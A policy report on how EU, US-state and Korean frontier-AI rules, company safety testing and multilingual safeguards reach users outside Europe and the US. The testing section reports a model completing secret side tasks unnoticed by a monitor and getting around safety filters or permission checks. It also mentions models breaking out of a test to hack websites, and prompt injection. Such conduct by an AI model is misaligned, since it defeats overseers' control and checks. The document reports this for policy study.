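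Much of this work concerns what the model can do, which changes little between countries. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to help with any request. Results from that version are useful to anyone worried about users in any country who remove the model's refusals.

Information about the results does not spread as easily. Signatories of the Code send a full report on each model to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The government of Indonesia can read the summary but has no right to the full report. The Seoul commitments give a company's home government a similar advantage over host countries, while the Code gives it to the AI Office even when the company is American.

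### A version sold only outside the EU

Companies often sell several versions of a model, and the hardest case for the Act is a version that nobody offers in Europe. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code sells its best model in the EU. It also uses that model to fine-tune a cheaper version with fewer filters, which it sells only in Indonesia and Nigeria.

The developer is clearly bound, because it has placed a model on the EU market. The cheaper version is probably part of the same model, because under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, whatever a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) counts as a single model. Under the Code, a model can also have many versions, including some with different safeguards.

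Samwald and colleagues then say that a signatory assessing and reducing systemic risk has to consider all the versions that "in aggregate" make up the risk. These include at least the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions "used widely". The text doesn't require the wide use to be in Europe. Elsewhere, the Code defines use as use by the signatory or other actors, again without mentioning place.

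If the cheaper version has millions of users in Indonesia and Nigeria, the developer's report to the AI Office should describe it and explain how its safeguards and risks differ from those of the European version. The Code requires this for versions that are on the market "and/or used", so the developer can't leave the cheaper version out merely because it isn't for sale in the Union.

The developer could reply that the Act regulates only what developers supply in the Union. The guidelines give this argument some support. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, every example in the final text is explicitly about the Union or European market. The European Commission also describes the Code as a way to ensure that models "placed on the European market" are safe.

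However, these texts explain what triggers the duties. They don't show that a provider with those duties may ignore part of a risk. Signatories to the Code are to interpret every commitment in light of the Code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Leaving a cheap version with weak filters out of the assessment would defeat that aim, because that version could be the easiest way for someone to get help with a biological weapon.

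The argument for applying the EU AI Act to a version of a model released only in Indonesia or Nigeria is strong if misuse there could affect Europe, but weak if the harm would stay in those countries. For example, if the version gave dangerous medical advice in Indonesian, the developer would probably have no duty under the Act to fix it.

Other sales arrangements give different results:

| What the developer does | Does it owe EU model duties? | What this means for users in Indonesia |
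|---|---|---|
| Sells the same version in the EU and Indonesia | Yes | They benefit from the assessment and from safeguards built into the model |
| Trains a separate model and never supplies or uses it in the EU | No | They get nothing from the Act, even if the developer is European |
| Finds a risk unacceptable, withdraws the model from the EU and continues selling it in Indonesia | Largely not after withdrawal | They may keep a model that Europeans can no longer buy |

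A serious weakness is that a developer could withdraw a risky model from the EU and keep selling it elsewhere. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories may continue to develop, supply or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards. They can limit a restriction or withdrawal to the EU, because "the market" in the AI Act means the EU market. The Code's references to development and use support a broader duty, and a developer that kept selling the model elsewhere would have trouble reconciling this with what it had signed. But the Act takes effect through supply in the EU, so it has less force over the developer once that supply stops. The Seoul promise not to deploy an unacceptably risky model "at all" applies in every market, but no regulator enforces it.

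### Who signed the Code and what the Commission can enforce

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must follow the Act either way. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, now lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must meet its transparency and copyright duties in other ways.

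Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. A company that hasn't signed must still assess and reduce systemic risks if it places a covered model on the EU market, and must show the AI Office by other means that it has done so. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

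Refusing the Code can also affect users outside Europe, because the rule that a company must count widely used versions and versions with few safeguards appears in the Code's glossary, not in the Act. Meta could therefore argue for a narrower definition of its model, and the AI Office would have to rely on the Act and the guidelines to respond. The July 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity through an implementing act, and their recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

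The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Some of these powers help people abroad more than others. A recall removes a model from the Union market but leaves it on sale in Indonesia. The AI Office can also ask a developer how a version sold in Indonesia affects the developer's risk assessment, provided the Office needs the answer to check compliance. If the Office then persuades the developer to retrain the model, users everywhere may benefit.

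The amendments left the first paragraph of Article 2 unchanged, so the Act reaches no further abroad than before. But they strengthened supervision of products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The AI Office alone now supervises most of these systems. It can order companies to give it access to the systems and explain how they work. It can also inspect premises in the Union and make a company's offer to fix a problem legally binding. A company could apply such a fix worldwide, but the new articles don't require it to.

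### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model. It defines a frontier model more narrowly than the Seoul commitments do, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A model trained with less computing is not covered, even if it matches the best in the world. The most demanding duties apply to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

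In the statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
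- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition covers victims and property anywhere. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent that killed 60 people in Jakarta, that would meet the definition just as an attack in San Francisco would. This makes SB 53 much broader geographically than the EU Act, which requires an impact on the Union market. But SB 53 covers a narrow range of harms. Wrong medicine doses that kill one patient at a time don't qualify, wherever the patients are.

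SB 53 also lacks the EU's export gap. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, without specifying where that party must be. A San Francisco company that released a new frontier model only in India would still have to publish a transparency report on it. The report must list the languages the model supports, but the company doesn't have to show that its safeguards work in each of them.

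Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes legally binding something the Seoul commitments left to the companies. If a company's framework promises to monitor all accounts for weapons-related misuse, the company would break California law by stopping that monitoring, even if it stopped only in South-East Asia. The company could avoid this by promising less in its framework, because the statute sets no minimum standard for monitoring and no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

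It is less certain which foreign companies SB 53 binds. Its definition of a frontier developer does not require an office or customers in California, but California courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct entirely outside the state unless lawmakers clearly intended them to. A Chinese developer with no presence in California could therefore argue that the law does not apply to it, and it might also fall below the revenue threshold for the stricter duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could hardly make that argument because they all have their headquarters in California. As a result, SB 53 gives users in Kenya more protection if they choose ChatGPT than if they choose DeepSeek.

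New York's RAISE Act explicitly limits its scope to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model on general sale in the United States would meet that test wherever its developer is based. The developer has to address risks of harm outside New York as well as within it. Lawmakers amended the act before it took effect to bring it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold for large developers and a similar definition of catastrophic risk.

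Illinois's SB 315 also applies to large frontier developers. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. If an auditor finds that a company isn't following its safety framework, the finding could help users in every country where the company relies on that framework.

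The bills in Congress to regulate frontier AI are not law.

### South Korea

Like the EU Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, can apply to foreign companies. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Foreign companies that exceed certain size thresholds and have no office in Korea must appoint a local representative. A US developer can therefore have duties under the act because it has many users in Korea, but not because it has users in Viet Nam.

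The Korean act's main safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet further criteria. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act doesn't require these risks to affect the Korean market, whereas systemic risks under EU law must affect the EU market. A single assessment could therefore also help users in Viet Nam if they use the same system.

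Korean exporters probably have less room to avoid these duties than European ones. The Korean act applies to companies that develop AI or provide products and services based on it, and its safety duties apply even if those companies have not placed a product on the Korean market. A developer in Seoul that trained a large system only for customers in Viet Nam would therefore appear to owe the same duties for its work in Korea. It would report the results to the Korean science ministry, and the act gives the Vietnamese government no right to see them.

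## Safety testing before release and whose risks it covers

Before releasing a frontier model, a company tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can do so in every country. But a model may be riskier in some countries than in others, because people there use a different version, connect it to different tools or have less protection when it makes a mistake.

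### How a company tests a model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the process in detail. Both names refer to the same model weights. Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted users.

Testing begins during training. Anthropic saves copies of the model at several points and measures how its dangerous abilities are developing. It also tests a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. A model that refuses to answer a question about a virus may still be capable of answering it, so testers need the helpful-only version to learn what a user could get by evading the safeguards.

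The company compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework, which has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

To test this, experts try to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help, then rate how much it contributed on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

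Automated tests produced mixed results. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology exam with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged about 0.22. Another test required it to design DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 but may have crossed CB-1, and treats it as if it had.

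Cybersecurity tests measure how well the model finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. Mythos 5.1 matched or beat its predecessor, Mythos 5, across Anthropic's internal tests. In earlier testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Tests for loss of control check whether a model could act against its developer's wishes and hide it. For example, testers give the model a secret side task and see whether a monitor notices. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing such tasks unnoticed. Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model got around safety filters or permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. Because of recent incidents during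 cybersecurity testing, Anthropic now rates the risk of a catastrophe from a misaligned model as low rather than very low.

Anthropic runs most of these tests itself. It also gives outside evaluators versions of the model with and without training to refuse harmful requests. Findings from one evaluator, the research group METR, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model poses a low risk of automating AI research. Government institutes may also test the model at this stage.

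The company then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with filters that check conversations as they happen, and pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. With these measures in place, it considers the risk from known chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, off general release because testing showed it was so much more capable than previous models, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

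### What the results show about other countries

A government with no testing staff can learn a lot from a system card. If experts in the United States find that a model can't replace a world-leading virologist, it can't replace one in Indonesia either. But this holds only for the model they tested, used with similar tools and instructions.

The version matters because Fable and Mythos respond differently to the same dangerous request, even though they share weights. Companies may also test weaker models less thoroughly. When a model doesn't advance the frontier, Anthropic sometimes skips its most demanding tests, such as trials of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. This is reasonable for biological weapons, because a weaker model should be less dangerous than one the company has already tested. That reasoning is less reassuring for everyday errors, which weaker models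 are likely to make more often.

Tools can add new risks. A web page or file may contain hidden instructions that hijack a model, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic tests for this separately when the model writes code, controls a computer or browses the web. If a firm in Jakarta connects the model to its payroll system, nobody will have tested that combination before release.

Anthropic found that the safety instructions it gives Claude on its website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A firm that uses the API may write weaker instructions, so its customers may get a less careful assistant than people who use Anthropic's website.

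Local conditions affect how much harm a model's abilities can do. For example, an exploit for a known Windows flaw can work only against a hospital that hasn't installed the fix. Persuasion is even harder to judge from a test. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well the model could sway real voters in Nigeria or any other country.

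The decision to release a model also depends on safeguards working wherever people use it. Anthropic considers the risk from known biological weapons low because it expects its filters to block most attempts to get help with them. If the filters work less well in some languages, the risk everywhere is higher than Anthropic thinks.

### Which governments test models before release

The US government has the broadest access. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major frontier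 labs, although Meta isn't among them.

The agreements let the center test models before public release and continue assessing them afterwards, CIO Dive reported. Participation is voluntary. The center's director, Chris Fall, said the purpose was to understand frontier AI "and its national security implications", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

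The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models since 2023 but can't compel companies to share them. Four developers promised it access at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park that year. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided it, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Access later improved, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

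In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. An official said the request was made "because they're American companies". The US government has since reversed course, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

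The dispute shows that a foreign institute needs the cooperation of both the company and its home government. The UK signed the Seoul statement and has a well-funded institute with years of experience, but lost access when the White House objected. A country with less expertise and less influence in Washington has little reason to expect better treatment.

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to start an international network of AI safety institutes. Member institutes can work together on testing methods, but companies still decide who gets access to unreleased models. Japan and Singapore both belong, but it is not publicly clear which models, if any, their institutes receive before release.

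In January 2025, India launched an institute that Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, calls the first in the "Global Majority", a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the West. At India's AI summit in February 2026, leading developers agreed to share usage data and to develop multilingual performance benchmarks, according to Abhishek Singh of the government's AI mission, quoted in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). These two promises, known as the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, could be useful to India, but they don't give its institute unreleased models to test.

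At the same summit, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described his country as the network's only member from the Global South. Kenya has also set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. But *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models. So far, membership has given Kenya more influence over how institutes test models than over which models it can test itself.

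Countries outside the network depend mainly on what companies and other governments publish. After a model is released, they can also pay for access like any other customer and test it with Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. If the developer publishes the weights, any government with enough computing power can examine the model as closely as the UK can. But tests that start after release cannot influence the decision to release.

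### Who received Anthropic's Mythos models

Companies sometimes restrict a powerful model so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. Axios reported, for example, that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Countries whose defenders are left out benefit less from this head start.

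The United States got most of the benefit from the Mythos models. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. In late June, the government let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations, according to Moon (2026), *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5 was limited to selected US organisations, although the UK institute could also test it.

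When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it again limited access to US organisations. It also left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad.

The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for nine days. The EU negotiated even though the AI Act lets it demand access to models on its market. The experience of the UK and the EU supports Thigo's statement at the February summit that "the global north of artificial intelligence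 is two countries and a few companies".

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2. The invitation is based on the applicant's work and does not mention nationality, but Anthropic decides who qualifies.

Delays in access matter because attackers don't need permission to use models with published weights. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, attackers will be able to download a model with equivalent hacking skills within months of Mythos 5's release. A bank in Lagos that can't use Mythos 5 in the meantime loses the head start that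 the restriction was meant to give defenders.

### How professionals use models in 24 countries

The Seoul commitments ask companies to consider the context in which models are used. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that this context varies widely. It describes interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, journalism and education. With some exceptions, interviewees in the Global South used the models more ambitiously and less cautiously than those in the Global North. Where institutions were short of staff, models had begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists.

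In Singapore's small claims tribunals, people represent themselves, and a chatbot gives them legal information. This helps people who can't afford advice, but a wrong answer could make someone lose their case. A lawyer in London who got the same wrong answer while drafting a letter would have a good chance of spotting it. In the United Arab Emirates, an AI tutor teaches thousands of students and translates lessons between English and Arabic. A mistranslation could mislead many of them before a teacher noticed.

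A test can measure how often a model gets the law wrong, but the harm also depends on whether anyone checks its answers. A company that assumes a professional will check them overlooks the foreseeable case in which no one does. The promise to consider context is a reason to include that case in its assessment. But bad legal advice is not a severe risk as the Seoul commitments use the term, so they would not require the company to hold the model back.

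The researchers also spoke to companies that develop language models. Some had examined outputs in countries outside the United States, but none reported evaluating harms in many countries at once. Companies usually assessed human rights risks, if they did so at all, when building the model into a product. That can still satisfy the Seoul commitments, but a company that examines one country at a time could easily miss how differently people use the same product elsewhere.

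Fifty-six interviews can't show how common each use is, and some of the project's evidence may predate current models because it began in 2023. But the interviews are enough to show that a company shouldn't treat cautious use by professionals as the norm everywhere.

A companion paper, *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), proposes a test for such differences. Testers choose tasks that could endanger people's rights in a particular setting. They then measure how widespread, serious and likely the harm would be, and work out what the results mean for each right. The paper applies the method to political journalism, but a developer could use it to test a tribunal chatbot before launch.

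### Which harms companies should test for

Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that international safety work concentrates on the wrong risks for many Africans. She distinguishes model risks, such as help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use AI on people. Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and a welfare system that offers no way to appeal. A model that passes every frontier safety test could still cause these harms.

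Some of the harms come from the model's own errors. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's report that AI had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. At the February summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency.

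Chandran (2026) makes a similar case in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, published in the magazine Rest of World. She begins with OpenAI's decision to pause training on a model over safety concerns, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test and hacked other websites. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* summarises her concern that everyday AI mistakes can have serious consequences in developing countries because of gaps in language and culture.

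Companies test for some everyday harms. The testing described in Anthropic's system card includes child safety, suicide, eating disorders and election integrity. But many standard tests assume an American setting. Okolo criticises widely used benchmarks for relying on knowledge of US law, politics and culture. The system card also includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which focuses on social biases in the English-speaking United States. A model could do well on it and still be prejudiced about caste in India.

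Defenders of the current priorities can reply that tests for severe risks protect everyone, including people in countries that contributed nothing to them. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would reach Nairobi, and countries with weak health systems might suffer most. Orembo herself accepts that these risks deserve serious attention. Defenders can also argue that harms that depend on local institutions are better left to local rules. A developer in San Francisco can't test whether a Kenyan welfare claimant will be able to appeal, and Kenyans may not want it to decide how their welfare system works.

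Testing everything everywhere would also be expensive. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, raised the problem of extending careful local evaluations to thousands of languages and cultural settings. Africa alone has more than 2,000 documented languages, according to Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub, which is working on 50 of them.

The case for local rules is strong for welfare appeals and credit scoring, where the government or the lender decides how to use the system. It is much weaker for medical mistranslations, which are faults in the model that the developer can find and correct before release. A health ministry can only warn people or restrict the product. Language failures belong in the developer's tests as much as questions about viruses do, although Orembo counts such failures as deployment risks. Cost justifies starting with the most widely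 spoken languages and the most dangerous uses, but it doesn't justify testing only in English.

Local rules also only work if someone can enforce them. Orembo points out that safety measures such as transparency reports depend on working courts, capable regulators and a press that can expose failures. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, complained at the summit that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A government that can't pass or enforce an AI law can still set conditions when it buys AI. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, sees public procurement as an important way for countries in the Global South to influence the market. A health ministry could require evidence that a model works in its patients' languages before paying for it, although a small buyer may struggle to get a large developer to comply.

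Local harms can also be large. Amnesty International believes that Facebook's algorithms intensified hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar before the mass killings of 2017. The commentary *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* warns that AI companies could repeat Facebook's neglect of communities abroad. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook chose which posts to show to millions of people, while a chatbot mostly answers one person at a time. But the Myanmar case shows that a technology can contribute to a catastrophe confined to one country, and a company that looks only for dangers that cross borders might miss one.

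Orembo recommends a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford to run their own. Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America are already pooling their work in the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which they launched at the summit in February. Its first projects include multilingual benchmarks and evaluations of health information systems. The network doesn't need a company's permission to test models on sale. But the results can influence a release only if developers run the same tests beforehand, which the Seoul commitments don't require.

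## How well safeguards work in other languages

A company can apply the same safeguards in every country and still protect some users better than others. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mainly from examples, most of which are in English. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and when they do, they cover only a few widely used ones. The forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

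Filters often have the same weakness, because many are also language models that learned from examples. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text for models to learn from, however many people speak it. Safety researchers often count Bengali as low-resource, even though it has more than 200 million speakers.

Fixes made to a model in English may not work in other languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes tests in which factual corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. Safeguards also weaken when people mix languages within a sentence, as many Hindi and Arabic speakers do every day. One remedy in the review looks promising. Adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen separately for each language, improved safety in ten languages without making the model less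 capable.

Outsiders can miss harm that is obvious to local people, so better translation would not solve the whole problem. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), a report from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a tester who asked a model for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A Singaporean would recognise the racial stereotypes, but a filter that looks for insults would probably find nothing to block.

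Safety filters can also reject harmless text. In a scenario from Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an asylum seeker asks a chatbot in Farsi whether he can refuse to unlock his phone for the Croatian authorities. A filter rejected the chatbot's answer as help with evading the police, apparently because it had trouble distinguishing the user's question from the chatbot's reply.

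### Models that fail most often in English

Researchers usually expect safeguards to be weakest in low-resource languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found many exceptions. They put 315 requests to 16 commercial models in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested each model at up to four settings for how much its answers vary, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million responses. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the responses. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human grader 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time about whether a response was safe.

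A failure rate alone doesn't explain why a model fails in, say, Swahili. The model may be careless in every language or weak only in Swahili. The request may also be hard for any model to handle, or the translation may be wrong. To separate these causes, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the model is the pupil, the harmful request is the question, and a safe response is the right answer:

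chance of a safe response = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general robustness, and δ is how much better or worse that model does in a particular language.
- β is how difficult the request is in English, and γ is how much difficulty the language adds to every request.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language.
- α is how sharply the request separates robust models from weaker ones.

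The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model's robustness equals the difficulty, the chance of a safe response is 50%. The terms δ, γ and τ are zero in English, the baseline.

If all models do worse on everything in Javanese, γ for Javanese rises. If only one model does worse there, its δ falls. If the models have unusual trouble with one request in one language, τ rises for that pair, and the researchers can look for the reason. One of the highest values of τ came from a Bengali translation that had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so a model that answered helpfully had not necessarily missed any danger.

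Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language: all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. None of the 12 GPT or 24 Gemini configurations did. Different settings of the same model behave much alike, so the count by model is more informative. Six of the 16 models failed most often in English.

The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was wider for the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. It failed to understand about 2% of requests in the languages they checked, and leaving those out changed the rates of unsafe responses by less than one percentage point.

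The pattern also appeared with a second set of requests, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Eight GPT configurations did worst in English only on the second set, and eight Grok configurations only on the first, so which models do worst in English depends partly on what the researchers ask.

A model that does better in other languages than in English can still be unsafe in them. Grok did best in Bengali, but even then it failed about four times as often as DeepSeek did across all ten languages. For a user in Dhaka, which model they used mattered more than whether they used Bengali or English.

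Zhang and colleagues also found signs that safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages, as expected. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another, so a company that tests each request once could miss a failure. About 44% of requests were harder for models to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and between 17% and 27% for the other languages.

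Poor translation explains little of this. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Some requests lost their force even when translated perfectly. For example, a request for a politician's US Social Security number refers to something Bangladesh doesn't have.

Most of the 16 models were small, fast ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and companies have since released much stronger models. The results are good evidence that safeguards don't always weaken outside English, but weak evidence about how current flagship models behave.

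### Four African languages and the 10% figure

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, seem to have found the opposite. They report that harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produce less than 10% of the "refusal signal" that English ones do. This figure describes activity inside the model, not how often the model refuses.

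The researchers used three models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model harmful and harmless prompts in English and recorded its internal activity about halfway through the network as a long list of numbers. They then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to measure how the model's internal state changes when a prompt is harmful. They did the same in each African language and calculated how much of the English change reappeared. A result of 100% would mean the full change reappeared, zero would mean none of it did, and a negative number would mean the model's state moved in the opposite direction.

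Eleven of the 12 combinations of model and language were below 10%, and about half were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

This result is a reason for concern about small downloadable models, whose developers haven't specifically trained them for safety in African languages. But it doesn't show that the models would answer the requests. The harmless prompts also came from different collections in different languages, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the type of text rather than in how dangerous the prompts were.

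The same researchers came closer to measuring refusals by estimating how likely each model was to give a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average was about 1%. However, this method misses refusals worded differently, and the models often broke down in these languages, repeating themselves or switching languages. When someone asked Qwen in Twi for an offensive joke, it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Among the more worrying failures, Mistral offered in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, although it had refused the same request in English.

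Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the models. Oppong and colleagues think the models understand the request but don't connect it to what they learned about danger in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to how the models act. The paper covers three open models of similar size and 23 languages, and cautions that frontier models may work differently.

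### Why the studies differ

| | Zhang and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 commercial models from five companies | Three downloadable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Languages besides English | Nine, including Chinese, Bengali and Swahili | Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili |
| Prompts | Requests translated from English | Questions translated from English, plus versions adapted to local usage |
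| Main measure | Whether the response was safe | How much of the model's internal reaction in English reappeared |

Swahili is the only language besides English in both studies, and no model is in both. The two results can also both be true, because a model might respond safely in Swahili without the internal reaction it has in English, or it might write Swahili too badly to help anyone do harm.

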